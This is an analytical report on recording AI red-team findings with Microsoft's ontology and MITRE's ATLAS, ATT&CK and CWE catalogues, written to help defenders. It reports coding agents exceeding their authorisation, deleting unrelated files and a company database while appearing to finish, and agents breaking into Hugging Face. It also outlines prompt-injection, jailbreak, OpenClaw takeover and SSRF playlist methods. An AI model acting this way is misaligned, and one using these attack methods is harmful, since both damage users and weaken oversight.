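More ordinary tasks produce lower rates. In about 7,500 runs across 500 harmless scenarios, Qu (2026, *Overeager Coding Agents*) measured how often agents did more than a user had authorised, such as deleting unrelated files. Agents overstepped in 5.4% to 27.7% of runs in three products that let them proceed freely, and in 0.2% to 4.5% of runs in a fourth that asks before continuing. In *SWE-MISBEHAVIOR* (2026), coding agents changed unrelated files in up to 21.5% of file-management tasks. Misbehaving agents often still appeared to have completed the job, so users may not notice the damage when it happens.

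Qu also found that a tester can hide the problem by writing too carefully. In a set of paired scenarios, Claude Code never overstepped when the prompt stated what it had permission to do, but did so in 17.1% of them when that statement was missing. Few people list everything an assistant must leave alone, so a tester who does is no longer imitating an ordinary user.

Some harmless requests lead the agent into a trap that someone else has set. Ding and colleagues gave agents 300 tasks with innocent instructions. In 159, the danger was in the agent's surroundings, such as a phishing page or a deceptive pop-up. In the other 141, carrying out the task itself caused harm, as when an agent forwarded a document that contained passwords. Claude 4.5 Sonnet caused harm in at least one of three attempts on 82.4% of the first group and 62.4% of the second. The rates for a single attempt would be lower.

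In the phishing tasks, a user asks the agent to log in to a website, and a criminal has built a fake version of that site. The ontology allows for more than one actor but does not require a record of what each one did. A record that names only one of them leaves out either the attack or the fact that the user made an ordinary request.

### The missing victim

The actor entry also does not show who is harmed. The harmed person's relation to the actor and to the system is different in the email example, the scam case and the distress case.

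| Case | Actor | Person harmed | That person's connection to the system |
|---|---|---|---|
| Email summary | A scammer who sends a message | The copilot's user | Asks for the summary and sees the malicious link |
| Automated scam | A scammer who operates the model | The person the model talks to | May not know that a model is involved |
| User in distress | The chatbot's user | The same user | Starts the conversation and receives the harmful reply |

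The whitepaper blurs these differences by using the word "user" for people in different roles. In its record of the scam case, the impact is that the "user" falls victim to a scam. Here "user" means the person talking to the automated scammer, although in the ordinary sense the scammer is the one using the model. In the email example, "user" means the copilot's customer, and in the distress case it means someone who is both actor and victim.

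The right protection depends on who is at risk. A chatbot can direct a distressed user to a crisis service, but the developer can't get a message to the victim of an automated scam, because the scammer controls what the victim hears.

All three impact entries mention the victim, at least in passing, but nothing in the ontology prompts the tester to say who the victim is, whether there are several, or how vulnerable they are. PocketOS makes software for car rental companies, so the loss of its database also harmed businesses that had never used the coding agent. Some could not find bookings for customers who had come to collect a car. A tester who described the impact as "deletion of data" would be correct but would leave out most of the people affected.

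Microsoft has parts of a remedy. The guidelines the team was writing for distressed users sort potential harms to the user by severity. Microsoft also advises teams to begin threat modelling by listing what they want to protect, including users' safety and their trust in the system. Bullwinkel and colleagues encourage other red teams to treat the ontology as modular, so a team could add a line for the victim without changing the other five parts.

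### When the actor is software

The ontology defines the actor as the "person or persons" whom the red team emulates. This definition works for an incident like the one at PocketOS, where a coding agent did the damage. The agent was part of the system, and the actor was the developer who had given it a routine task. A red team could play the developer and record the agent's behaviour as a failure of the product.

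The definition works less well when an agent attacks from outside. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, as OpenAI and the research organisation METR reported in August. A red team preparing its company for such an attack would have no obvious person to list as the actor.

The entry could name the people who operate the agents as the actor, but if they did not want an attack, it would describe a break-in by a benign actor. It could name the agents instead, but the ontology also records the actor's intent, and a program's intent is hard to establish. Jones and colleagues face this problem when they try to distinguish an agent's pursuit of a harmful outcome from a slip, such as clicking "Delete" instead of "Save". They look for evidence in the reasoning that the agent writes out as it works, but warn that this text may not reflect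 what produced the behaviour. One of the agents they tested, OpenAI's Operator, does not write out its reasoning.

Access and knowledge are easier to establish than intentions. A red team can find out whether an agent is able to send prompts, plant documents or change a software package without deciding whether it has intentions. Natanzi and Tang devised their categories for attackers in general, but most would fit an attacking agent with little change. That is another reason to include access in the actor entry.

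The same difficulty can arise inside a single product when one agent divides a job into steps and another carries them out. Ding and colleagues found that Claude 4.5 Sonnet caused harm on 73.0% of their tasks when it worked alone and on 92.7% when it took its instructions from GPT-5. To find out why, they chose 43 tasks that Claude had refused on its own but had gone along with when paired with GPT-5. Claude caused harm in 27.9% of these tasks when they gave it the user's original request again, and in 79.1% when they gave it GPT-5's list of steps instead. Each step looked harmless, and the list as a whole no longer made the purpose of the job clear.

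If the system under test includes both the agent that carries out the steps and the program that instructs it, the actor is still the person who made the request. When a team tests only the agent, the instructions come from the other program, and the tester has to imitate that program to reproduce the failure. Extending the definition of an actor to "a person or software agent" would cover this case as well as attacks from outside, provided that the record also includes who started the agent and what they asked it to do.

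## Tactics, techniques and procedures: how the steps of an attack are recorded

After choosing an actor, which can be a person or a software agent, a red team has to describe what that actor does. The ontology records these actions as tactics, techniques and procedures (TTPs), which describe one attack at three levels of detail.

### One attack at three levels

The attack on the video-processing application shows how the levels differ. Its tactics are reconnaissance (gathering information about the target), initial access (getting into the system) and privilege escalation (gaining permissions the attacker should not have). Many unrelated attacks follow the same sequence of tactics, so tactics are useful for comparing attacks but give an engineer little detail to act on.

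The techniques are more specific. The attacker scans the application's services, exploits a program exposed to the internet, and then exploits a software flaw to gain higher permissions. An engineer can tell what kind of attack this is but still cannot repeat it.

The procedure gives the steps. The attacker finds out which services the application uses, builds a malicious file in a video playlist format, sends it to the service and checks the reply for details of internal resources. To reproduce the attack exactly, an engineer would also need the file and the FFmpeg version number, neither of which Bullwinkel and colleagues include in the published account.

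The levels also help in judging a fix. Blocking that one file would stop the procedure but not the technique, because an attacker could build another file. Microsoft updated FFmpeg, which removed the known flaw. It also isolated the component from network resources, which limits what an attacker could gain from an undiscovered flaw.

### ATT&CK and ATLAS

Testers can compare their findings only if they use the same names for the same methods. Microsoft's team therefore takes its tactics and techniques from MITRE's two public catalogues where it can.

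ATT&CK covers conventional attacks on company networks, mobile devices and industrial control systems. MITRE released version 20 on 13 October 2026. *Updates* (2026) lists 15 tactics, 227 techniques and 479 sub-techniques, which are narrower forms of a technique, in the part on company networks. That part also covers 178 groups of attackers, 842 pieces of software and 57 campaigns.

MITRE's *ATLAS* (2026) is much smaller, with 16 tactics, 101 techniques and 77 sub-techniques in version 2026.07. It is growing quickly. In September 2025 it had 66 techniques and 46 sub-techniques, according to MITRE's *Updates* (2025). *MITRE ATLAS Grows through Collaboration with CTID and Industry* (Cunningham and Dotter, 2026) describes an effort to cover more attacks on AI agents and language models, and a move to monthly releases.

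| ATLAS tactic | What the attacker is trying to do |
|---|---|
| Reconnaissance | Gather information for planning the attack |
| Resource Development | Create, buy or steal what the attack will need |
| Initial Access | Get into the AI system |
| AI Model Access | Gain some level of access to the model |
| Execution | Run malicious code |
| Persistence | Keep access after restarts or changed passwords |
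| Privilege Escalation | Gain higher permissions |
| Defense Evasion | Avoid detection |
| Credential Access | Steal account names and passwords |
| Discovery | Learn about the AI environment |
| Lateral Movement | Move to other parts of the environment |
| Collection | Gather data and AI files worth stealing |
| AI Attack Staging | Prepare the attack on the model |
| Command and Control | Communicate with compromised systems |
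| Exfiltration | Get the stolen data out |
| Impact | Manipulate, disrupt or destroy systems and data |

ATLAS links fourteen of these tactics to equivalents in ATT&CK. The two exceptions are AI Model Access and AI Attack Staging. AI Model Access covers levels of access from using a product that contains a model to full knowledge of the model's internals. AI Attack Staging includes training a stand-in for the target model and crafting data to feed to the target.

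Attacks do not always follow the order of the list. AI Attack Staging comes thirteenth, for example, but an attacker can do some of it offline before contacting the target. The whitepaper avoids this problem by numbering the tactics in each case.

The catalogues and the ontology also use the word "impact" differently. In ATLAS, Impact is a tactic that covers things an attacker does, such as destroying data, while in the ontology it is the harm that results. Similarly, the record of the video-processing case lists "privilege escalation" as both the third tactic and the impact. The phrase describes a step in the attack better than a harm, since a product team would still want to know what the attacker could read or change with the extra permissions.

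Every entry in ATT&CK and ATLAS has a code. In ATT&CK, TA marks a tactic and T marks a technique, so active scanning in the video-processing case is T1595. ATLAS codes begin with AML and use the same letters, plus M for a mitigation and CS for a case study. In ATLAS, digits after a second full stop mark a sub-technique. For example, AML.T0051 is prompt injection, and AML.T0051.001 is its indirect form. An ATLAS entry also has a description, the dates it was created and last changed, the kinds of system it applies to, and links to the tactics it serves. If ATT&CK has an equivalent entry, the ATLAS entry gives its ATT&CK code too.

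Since September 2025, each ATLAS technique has also had a maturity grade, which MITRE defines as the level of evidence behind the technique's use. The lowest grade, "Feasible", requires only that the technique has worked in a research or academic setting, and the higher grades are "Demonstrated" and "Realized". An ATLAS code therefore identifies an attack as a recognised type without showing that any criminal has tried it.

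The grades do not measure how common an attack is, either. *LLM Prompt Injection*, in the copy on the insidejob website, grades the technique "Realized" and explains that it has appeared in real attacks. The same site's *LLM Jailbreak* grades jailbreaking only "Demonstrated", although people often publish prompts known to work, according to MITRE's own description. A grade seems to depend on whether someone has documented an incident, which rarely happens when a person jailbreaks a chatbot at home.

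### Instructions written across an image

The whitepaper's first case study shows how the codes work in a complete record. Testers wrote malicious instructions across an image to attack a vision language model, which takes an image and a text prompt and replies in text.

| Part | Entry in the image case |
|---|---|
| System | A vision language model |
| Actor | An adversarial user |
| Tactic and technique 1 | ML Model Access: ML Model Inference API Access (AML.T0040) |
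| Tactic and technique 2 | Defense Evasion: LLM Prompt Injection (AML.T0051) |
| Procedure | Overlay an image with text containing malicious instructions; send it to the model's programming interface |
| Weakness | Insufficient safety training |
| Impact | Generation of illegal content |

AML.T0040 means the attacker sends requests to the model through its programming interface, as any customer might. It appears in four of the five case studies, including the one whose actor is an average user asking for pictures of a secretary and a boss. It is hardly an attack on its own, but it shows that the tester needed no special access.

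AML.T0051 covers prompts that make a model act in unintended ways. The whitepaper puts it under Defense Evasion because the injection gets past the model's refusals. ATLAS now lists it only under Execution, and Microsoft's June 2026 report on AI agents treats planted instructions as a form of initial access. All three labels are defensible because, as MITRE's *LLM Prompt Injection* explains, an injection can give an attacker a foothold, bypass the model's defences or issue privileged commands. But a team that searched its old findings by tactic could miss many prompt injections, so searching by technique is safer.

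The two-step procedure gives an engineer enough detail to try the attack but not to check a fix, because it omits the wording on the image, the accompanying text prompt and the number of attempts. The model complied often but not always, so an engineer whose first attempt failed could not tell whether the fix had worked or the model had happened to refuse.

### Jailbreak or prompt injection?

Bullwinkel and colleagues call the image attack a jailbreak in the title of the case but code it as prompt injection. They code the scam case as LLM Jailbreak (AML.T0054). They do not explain the difference, but the most likely reason is how the instructions reached the model. In the image case, the instructions were inside a picture, which a developer might expect the model to describe rather than obey. In the scam case, the testers wrote a prompt with arguments that stopped the model from refusing.

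MITRE's definitions do not settle the matter, because both cases fit both entries. *LLM Jailbreak* covers getting a model to override its safety behaviour and produce output it is meant to withhold. *Direct*, the entry for prompt injection by the model's own user, includes misusing the model to generate harmful content. The image case counts as direct because the attacker sent the image directly, whereas *Indirect* covers only prompts the model takes in through a separate channel, such as a database or website.

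Other sources distinguish jailbreaks from prompt injections differently. Real Python's *jailbreak*, a glossary entry for programmers, separates them by what the attack targets rather than how it arrives. A jailbreak targets the model's restrictions on its own output, while a prompt injection exploits the way an application joins untrusted text to a more trusted prompt. 0din's *Guardrail Jailbreak*, part of a guide for people who report flaws in AI models, also treats the model itself as the target of a jailbreak, but its references include both ATLAS's jailbreak entry and the prompt injection entry from OWASP, a software security organisation. IBM's *AI jailbreak* classes prompt injection as a kind of jailbreak, whereas Microsoft has called a jailbreak a kind of prompt injection.

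Real Python's distinction is the most useful for a red team because it shows what to fix. If the attacker overcame the model's refusal to produce harmful content, the developer can improve the safety training or filter the output. If the attacker replaced the developer's or user's instructions, the application needs better ways to separate trusted from untrusted text and to limit what the model can do. By this distinction, the image and scam cases are jailbreaks, and the scammer's email is a prompt injection.

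Some attacks are both prompt injections and jailbreaks. For example, text hidden in a web page might redirect an assistant and also cause it to write something it would normally refuse to. A record of that attack should include the codes for both techniques, since fixing one problem would leave the other.

The choice of code affects any count a team makes later. A search of the whitepaper's cases for AML.T0054 would find the scam but miss the image attack. In a larger collection, searching for AML.T0051 would return cases of users asking for illegal content mixed with cases of outsiders stealing mail. Sub-technique codes help separate such cases by distinguishing direct from indirect injections, but the whitepaper records only the parent code.

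The distress case lists "LLM Roleplaying" as a technique and gives no code. MITRE's jailbreak entry now includes role-play among its common strategies, so a tester looking for the closest match today could record a suicidal user's conversation as a jailbreak. The team's rule is to use the catalogues "whenever possible", and here it is better to leave the code out.

### When the labels change

In April 2026, version 19 of MITRE's ATT&CK replaced the Defense Evasion tactic with two new ones, Stealth and Defense Impairment, in the part that covers company networks (*Updates*, 2026). Three of the whitepaper's five cases use a tactic called Defense Evasion. SCYTHE, a security company, explains that Stealth means hiding, while Defense Impairment means breaking the defender's ability to detect anything. It warns that every detection rule, report and coverage map that refers to Defense Evasion now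 has to refer to one of the new tactics instead.

The three cases take their labels from ATLAS, which still has Defense Evasion in version 2026.07, so the labels remain valid there. But ATLAS gives TA0005 as the equivalent tactic in ATT&CK, and that code now belongs to Stealth. In the scam case, the scammer used the jailbreak to try to change what the model would agree to do, and it could succeed even if the developer read every word of the prompt. Anyone who followed the link to Stealth would wrongly conclude that the jailbreak was a way of hiding. Defense Impairment fits little better, since the jailbreak leaves the developer's monitoring intact.

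A code can remain useful after a name changes. The whitepaper's "ML Model Access" is now "AI Model Access", but AML.T0040 still leads to it. But a code's meaning can also narrow while the code stays the same, as happened with TA0005. A later reader can work out what the tester meant if the record gives the code, the name and the version of the catalogue; the whitepaper's records omit the version.

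MITRE calls an entry "revoked" when another entry replaces it and "deprecated" when it drops the entry without a replacement. In version 19, for example, MITRE replaced "Default Credentials" in the catalogue for industrial systems with "Insecure Credentials: Default Credentials". Software can update old records after a replacement like this, but when MITRE splits a category, someone has to reread each finding and decide where it belongs. A deprecated entry can also return, as one technique for mobile devices did in version 20 after last appearing in version 11.

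MITRE keeps earlier editions of the ATT&CK website, so readers can still interpret old records. MITRE's *Version History* lists version 16.1 as current from 31 October 2024 to 21 April 2025, which includes the whitepaper's publication in January 2025. Readers can use that edition to look up what T1190 meant to Microsoft's testers.

Version 20 creates a different problem. MITRE added "AI-focused and AI-enabled" techniques to the part on company networks, and a campaign entry for an AI-assisted breach of Mexican government infrastructure. Older records are still correct, but some may lack a code that a tester would add today. A company that compared its findings from 2025 and 2027 might see a rise in AI techniques that came partly from the new entries. It would have to recode the older findings to make a fair comparison.

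Catalogues make findings easier to compare now, but findings stay useful later only if the steps are described clearly enough to be relabelled. A tester can relabel "overlay an image with text containing malicious instructions" under any future scheme, but can do much less with "Defense Evasion" alone.

### Attacks in several steps

Bullwinkel and colleagues outline a three-step operation. The testers first used prompts in a language with little training data to identify the application's internal functions. They then used an indirect prompt injection to make the system write a script that called those functions. Finally, they ran the script, which sent out a user's private data. The testers wrote all the prompts by hand.

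Each step supplied something the next one needed. The script could not have called the functions if the testers had not known about them, and the data would not have moved if the script had not run. An unordered list of techniques would not show that a product team can stop the attack at any of three points.

Labelling the steps takes some judgement as well. The whitepaper calls the search for internal functions "reconnaissance", but in ATLAS it could also be Discovery, the tactic for learning about a system and its surroundings, often after getting in. The label depends on whether an attacker already exchanging messages with a chatbot counts as being inside it.

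An attack succeeds only if every step does. Suppose, with invented figures, that the first step works 90% of the time, the second works in 50% of the cases where the first has worked, and the third works in 40% of the cases where both have. The whole attack then succeeds 18% of the time (0.9 × 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.18). If an attacker makes ten independent attempts, the chance that all of them fail is 0.82¹⁰, or about 14%, so the chance that at least one succeeds is about 86%.

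An attacker who can retry single steps is even more likely to succeed, because once they know the names of the functions, they don't have to find them again. With up to ten attempts at each step, the chance of completing the chain rises to about 99%. An indirect injection may not allow these retries, because each attempt can depend on the victim opening another document or asking for another summary.

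The calculation also assumes that attempts are independent, which they often aren't. If a filter blocks the script every time, ten attempts are no more likely to succeed than one. An 18% success rate across many products could mean that the attack nearly always works on a few of them and never on the rest.

The same arithmetic shows the value to the defender of fixing one step thoroughly. Cutting the last step's success rate from 40% to 4% would reduce the success rate of the whole chain to 1.8% per attempt, or about 17% over ten independent attempts. A record of the success rate for each step, unlike a single rate for the whole attack, would show the product team where such a fix might be possible. The whitepaper gives neither kind of rate for its three-step operation.

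### Mapping OpenClaw

The most detailed recent example of this kind of record concerns OpenClaw, an open-source AI agent that can act on a user's computer and accounts without constant supervision. In late January and early February 2026, security researchers published several ways to take it over. MITRE (2026) mapped four of them to ATLAS in a report dated 9 February, six days after the latest of the four was published.

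In the earliest case (AML.CS0048), a researcher found hundreds of OpenClaw control panels open to the internet. The agent's configuration file contained credentials for other services. The researcher could also use the chat window to make the agent run its tools, and this led to full control of the container, the isolated environment in which the agent ran.

In the next case study (AML.CS0049), researchers hid a malicious prompt in a "skill", an add-on that users download from a shared registry. When the skill ran, an attacker could execute code on the user's machine. The researchers also exploited flaws in a programming interface to make the skill look trustworthy, and it reached more than 4,000 downloads within an hour.

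The other two began with web pages. In AML.CS0050, a single click on a malicious link opened a page that connected to the OpenClaw software on the user's machine and changed the agent's settings. An attacker could then turn off the requests for confirmation and run commands outside the agent's protected environment. In AML.CS0051, the security company HiddenLayer put hidden instructions in a page and imitated the special markers that OpenClaw uses to control its model. The model ran a script that added the attacker's instructions to its future system prompts, so the attacker could keep sending it commands from a remote server.

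MITRE drew the four attacks as a graph, with techniques as the nodes, to see which techniques recurred. The common ones included direct and indirect prompt injection, making the agent use its tools, and changing the agent's configuration. MITRE listed mitigations for most of the techniques, but listed those for changing the agent's configuration as "Still Under Investigation".

Sundar (2026), in *MITRE ATLAS OpenClaw Investigation Discovers New and Likeliest Techniques*, goes further and calls the recurring techniques chokepoints "that adversaries rely on". That claim is based on only four cases, all of them the work of researchers. The cases show which methods researchers found quickly when they looked for flaws in a new product. Criminals may well use the same methods, but the graph contains no criminal attacks to confirm this.

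MITRE also reported seven new techniques "unique to OpenClaw", but noted that others had already demonstrated or used all the techniques elsewhere. These statements are hard to reconcile unless "new" means new to ATLAS. Escaping from a restricted environment to the machine that hosts it, for instance, is familiar in conventional security. MITRE grades most of the techniques in its table "Demonstrated". Those it grades "Realized" include tampering with the software or models an agent depends on and sending data out through the agent's tools.

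The same table shows how easily techniques and weaknesses are confused. Its column of OpenClaw's vulnerabilities includes a clear weakness: the agent stores text from web pages and commands from its user in the same memory, without recording how far to trust each. But the column's entry for prompt injection describes instructions being injected through search results, messages and skills, which is the attack itself. Under the ontology, this would be a TTP, and the weakness would be whatever in OpenClaw let those instructions work.

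People inside and outside a project can use the same catalogue to describe attacks. OpenClaw's *Threat model (MITRE ATLAS)*, which the project's community maintains, uses ATLAS to describe threats to the agent, its connections to messaging services such as WhatsApp and Slack, and the marketplace for skills. A maintainer can therefore compare MITRE's findings with the project's own list without translating between two sets of terms.

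### Simple methods and calculated ones

As MITRE describes them, none of the OpenClaw attacks involved calculating an input from the model's internal workings. This fits one of the whitepaper's lessons, "You don't have to compute gradients to break an AI system". A gradient shows how small changes to an input would affect the model's output. In a gradient-based attack, the attacker starts with some text or an image, calculates which changes would make the desired output more likely, applies them and repeats. With text, the result is often a string of nonsense attached to an ordinary request.

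Bullwinkel and colleagues base this lesson partly on the 2022 phishing study mentioned earlier, in which Apruzzese and colleagues compared academic work on attacks with what attackers did in practice. Apruzzese's team examined 100 pages that appeared designed to get past a machine-learning detector, and the tricks they found required some knowledge of phishing but no mathematics. The study is good evidence about real criminals, but it concerns a system that classified web pages. People attack language models by different means, and few had tried to do so in 2022.

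For generative AI, the whitepaper relies mainly on the team's experience. The team found that basic techniques often worked as well as gradient-based ones and sometimes better, though the whitepaper gives no success rates for either. One basic technique, Crescendo, begins with harmless questions and moves gradually towards a forbidden subject. The whitepaper also reports that handwritten jailbreaks circulate on online forums much more widely than calculated strings. That is some evidence of what people use, but someone with a valuable calculated attack would have good reason not to share it.

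Newer evidence mostly supports this. In the simulated marketplace fraud described earlier, several models took the buyer's money without a jailbreak, which is simpler still. The OpenClaw cases show that capable researchers could take over an agent through exposed control panels, a malicious add-on or hidden text. But neither source records criminals choosing between methods, so both are better evidence that simple attacks work than that real attackers prefer them.

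Attackers also have more options than the whitepaper's slogan suggests. MITRE describes automated methods that generate jailbreaks at scale, some by imitating handwritten strategies and others by searching for effective strings. Some of these methods require only query access, so they work against commercial models. PyRIT, the Microsoft team's testing tool, includes several automated strategies, including a version of Crescendo. An attacker with such a tool doesn't need access to a model's internals or much skill at writing prompts.

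Attackers can sometimes calculate inputs that make a model fail even without access to its weights. CyberDefenders' *What Is MITRE ATLAS?* describes a 2020 exercise in which Microsoft's red team attacked an internal model that allocated cloud resources. The team sent the model enough queries to build a working copy, looked for inputs that the copy handled badly, and used them to make the real model approve requests it should have denied. If a model's developer has published its weights, an attacker can skip the copying and calculate such inputs on the model itself.

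The whitepaper's advice to put simple techniques and attacks on the whole system first is sound, even though the evidence about criminals is thin. A simple attack takes less effort to test, and if it works, an attacker has little reason to try a harder one. Bullwinkel and colleagues similarly explain that attackers prefer simple methods because most models take little effort to jailbreak. That preference could change as developers close off the easy methods and calculated attacks become more worthwhile, and a red team that never tries calculated attacks would be slow to notice.

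## The weakness: what makes the attack possible

The ontology has a separate entry for the flaw that an attack exploits, called the weakness, so that testers do not confuse it with the attacker's method or the resulting harm. A simple attack and a calculated one may exploit the same weakness, and a developer who repairs it stops both.

### Three uses of "prompt injection"

People use the term "prompt injection" for the technique, the weakness and the impact alike. MITRE's ATLAS catalogue lists it as a technique. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, David C's post for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), describes it as a class of application vulnerability. Bullwinkel and colleagues mention prompt injections alongside data theft when they explain what they count as security impacts. According to SC Media's *OWASP updates top 10 security risks for LLM applications*,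 OWASP's 2026 list ranks it first among the "risks" to such applications, a word broad enough to cover the technique, the weakness and the impact.

In the email example, the technique is prompt injection, the weakness is the model's difficulty in telling instructions from data, and the impact is stolen data or malware. If a report listed "prompt injection" for all three, a product team could not learn from it what to fix or how much the problem matters.

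Bullwinkel and colleagues use "weakness" and "vulnerability" interchangeably, but MITRE's *CWE Glossary* distinguishes them. It defines a weakness as a condition that could contribute to vulnerabilities, and a vulnerability as a resulting flaw that someone can exploit to damage a component's confidentiality, integrity or availability. For example, failing to check a file's type before accepting it is a weakness. If that failure lets the upload page in a company's product accept a malicious program, the product has a vulnerability.

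MITRE's definition of a vulnerability excludes many of the red team's safety findings. For example, it excludes a chatbot that responds badly to a suicidal user, because the chatbot has leaked nothing and is still running. The glossary of NIST, the US standards institute, defines a *weakness* more broadly as a "defect or characteristic that may lead to undesirable behavior", which covers both the chatbot and the upload page. One of NIST's definitions of a vulnerability also allows for benign users, because it includes weaknesses that someone could trigger by accident, but the result must still violate the system's security policy.

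### Kinds of flaw and particular flaws

The Common Weakness Enumeration (CWE) is MITRE's list of types of flaw. As OpenSSF's *Common Weakness Enumeration (CWE)* explains, a CWE number identifies a type, whereas a number from the Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE) list identifies a publicly known flaw in a specific product. According to MITRE's *About CWE*, the CWE list is meant to show developers which weaknesses lead to vulnerabilities so that they can remove them before release, when repairs are easier and cheaper. Version 5.0, released on 28 October 2026, has 956 weaknesses, according to MITRE's *News & Events* (2026).

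CWE has had an entry for prompt injection, *CWE-1427*, since November 2024, two months before Microsoft published the ontology. MITRE had earlier added prompt injection as an example under command injection (CWE-77), in which an attacker's input changes the commands a program sends. CWE-1427 is titled "Improper Neutralization of Input Used for LLM Prompting" and covers products that build prompts from outside data in such a way that the model can't distinguish a user's input from the developer's instructions. MITRE gives "prompt injection" as an alternative name but labels it "attack-oriented", because attackers can also modify prompts by exploiting other weaknesses.

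This complicates the choice of a code for the scammer's email. MITRE warns that an indirect injection may have a different root cause, such as an application's use of a source it should not have trusted. But an email copilot has to read messages from strangers, so it cannot avoid untrusted sources. CWE-1427 still fits if the application adds the message to the prompt without an effective way to mark it as data.

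Two more codes apply to parts of the same attack. MITRE's *Weaknesses Related to AI/ML Products* includes CWE-1426, for products that do not properly check a generative model's output, which applies here because the copilot displays the malicious link without checking it. In the version where the copilot sends the stolen data out itself, CWE-250 also applies, because the copilot has more privileges than it needs to write a summary. Each code suggests a different repair: building the prompt differently for CWE-1427, checking the output for CWE-1426, and removing the permission for CWE-250. A tester who recorded only CWE-1427 would draw attention to the first repair and might leave out the other two, which are easier to enforce.

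MITRE's list of weaknesses in AI products had 17 entries in April 2026, of which four were specific to AI. The other 13, such as missing authorisation, occur in all kinds of software. MITRE observes that many publicly reported AI vulnerabilities result from such ordinary weaknesses. It also admits that common AI attacks are still hard to distinguish from the weaknesses behind them, partly because much of the research has focused on attacks.

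Few CVE records use the new code so far. GCVE's *Improper Neutralization of Input Used for LLM Prompting*, a page in a public vulnerability database, lists 19 vulnerabilities under CWE-1427. GCVE lists 6,723 for the weakness in Microsoft's video-processing case. The difference is poor evidence of how common the two flaws are, because the older entry dates from 2013 and records have been assigned to it for over eleven years longer.

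CVE records also suit some flaws better than others. In CVE-2024-3303, which GCVE lists under CWE-1427, an attacker could use prompt injection to extract the contents of a private issue from GitLab, a platform for software developers. The record lists the affected versions, so customers can check whether they need to update. No equivalent update exists for the general tendency of language models to mix instructions with data. A company can fix how its own product handles that tendency, and a CVE record can describe the fix, but another product built on the same model may need its own record.

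### An outdated video tool

Only one of the whitepaper's five case studies, the one on video processing, identifies the weakness by a CWE code. The application used an outdated version of FFmpeg, which introduced server-side request forgery (SSRF, CWE-918).

MITRE's *CWE-918* describes a web server that receives a web address or similar request and fetches the contents without sufficiently checking that the request is going to the expected destination. This is dangerous because a firewall may stop outsiders from contacting a company's internal machines but allow requests from the company's own server. An attacker who can choose the address can use the server to make requests that the firewall would otherwise block.

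Bullwinkel and colleagues publish only an outline of their attack, which used a file in the m3u8 format. Such a file is a playlist, a short text that lists where a video player can find the pieces of a video. SSRF through a playlist generally works like this:

1. The attacker finds a service that accepts video files from the public and processes them on the company's server.
2. The attacker makes a playlist that gives the address of an internal resource where the address of a piece of video should be.
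3. The attacker uploads the playlist, and the video software on the server opens it.
4. The software requests the internal address. The machine at that address receives a request from inside the network and answers it.
5. The application's reply to the attacker reveals something about the internal resource.

The playlist is part of the technique. The weakness is the missing check in step 4, without which the file would be harmless.

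An engineer can use the code to look up how to prevent and find the weakness. MITRE recommends limiting the server's requests to a list of approved destinations, enforced in the application or by a firewall. If the product has to connect to arbitrary addresses, developers can block private ones instead, although attackers can often get around such a list. MITRE also rates automated analysis of source code as highly effective at finding this weakness. The analysis traces data from where a user supplies it to where the server sends a request, without needing to run the program.

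The weakness entry for this case contains only the code for SSRF, which MITRE classifies as a "resultant" weakness, one that typically depends on another weakness. Here the application relied on an outdated version of FFmpeg, which Microsoft later updated and isolated from the network. Bullwinkel and colleagues recommend regular updates and isolation in their commentary, but the weakness entry omits the outdated component. The ontology allows several weaknesses for one attack, and a second entry for this component would have given the product team a reason to look for other old software.

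Generative AI systems still have such flaws. MITRE describes SSRF as often prevalent in AI products and cites an LLM toolkit that fetched images from any address it received. In April 2026, attackers exploited this flaw to scan for open network ports. In another MITRE example, a prompt injection makes an application fetch an address chosen by the attacker. This attack relies on both the weakness that allows prompt injection and SSRF, so fixing either could stop it.

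### "Insufficient safety training"

The weakness entries in the other four case studies are much vaguer. For the image attack and the automated scam, the entry is "insufficient" safety training, and for the distressed user it is "improper" safety training. For the image generator that Microsoft tested for gender stereotypes, it is "model bias".

Recording a weakness as "insufficient safety training" adds almost nothing to the description of the impact. If a model produced illegal content, for example, the entry means only that its training was insufficient to prevent illegal content. MITRE discourages the word "insecure" in the names of weaknesses because it gives no hint of the developer's actual error, and "insufficient safety training" has the same defect. The word "insufficient" is reasonable in itself. MITRE uses it for properties that vary in strength, where the acceptable level depends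 on the context and on how much risk people will tolerate. Safety training is such a property, since a refusal rate that is good enough for a writing assistant may be too low for a medical tool.

The team's results would have supported a more specific entry for the image attack, such as "refusals learned for text do not carry over to text inside images", which would tell the developers what kind of examples to add to the training data. For the distressed user, later experiments by Peart and colleagues suggest a similarly specific weakness, that the model misses warning signs spread over several messages.

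Attributing the weakness to training also favours retraining as the remedy. A company that builds its product on another company's model usually cannot retrain it, but it can filter the output. In that case, the same finding could go under CWE-1426, which covers products that do not check a model's output against their security, content or privacy policy. Neither label is wrong, and the better one depends on who will receive the report and what they can change.

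Testers may not be able to explain the failure any further. Bullwinkel and colleagues acknowledge that they have little insight into why a particular prompt elicits harmful content or which other prompts would do the same, because nobody understands the internal workings of complex models well enough. By contrast, an engineer can point to an SSRF flaw in the code. A tester who cannot find a cause inside the model can still describe when the failure occurs and when it doesn't, by running more tests and recording which variations the model refused and which it accepted.

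### Why language models mix instructions with data

The weakness behind the scammer's email is better understood than the one in the video tool, but harder to repair. David C explains it by comparing it to SQL injection, a flaw security engineers have known about for nearly 30 years.

SQL is a language for giving commands to databases. If a website lets visitors look up an order by typing a name, a careless developer might build the database command by pasting in whatever the visitor types. A visitor who types SQL instead of a name can then change the command, and may be able to read or alter the entire database. The standard fix is a parameterised query, in which the developer sends the command with a gap for the name. The database treats whatever fills the gap as a value to look up, never as part of the command.

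A language model's prompt has no such gap. The model repeatedly predicts the next token, which is a word or piece of a word, from the text so far. The developer's instructions, the user's request and a stranger's email all go into the same sequence. David C describes a recruitment tool that uses a model to score CVs. A candidate can hide an instruction in the CV to approve it, and the model has no separate channel that marks this instruction as text to assess rather than obey.

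Training a model to prioritise certain instructions, or marking outside text as data, only makes a successful prompt injection less likely, whereas a parameterised query rules out SQL injection. David C therefore thinks it quite possible that prompt injection will never be completely fixed. The NCSC used to be more comfortable comparing the two attacks. Malwarebytes' *Prompt injection is a problem that may never be fixed, warns NCSC* (2025) reports that two years earlier the NCSC had suggested prompt injection might become the "SQL injection of the future".

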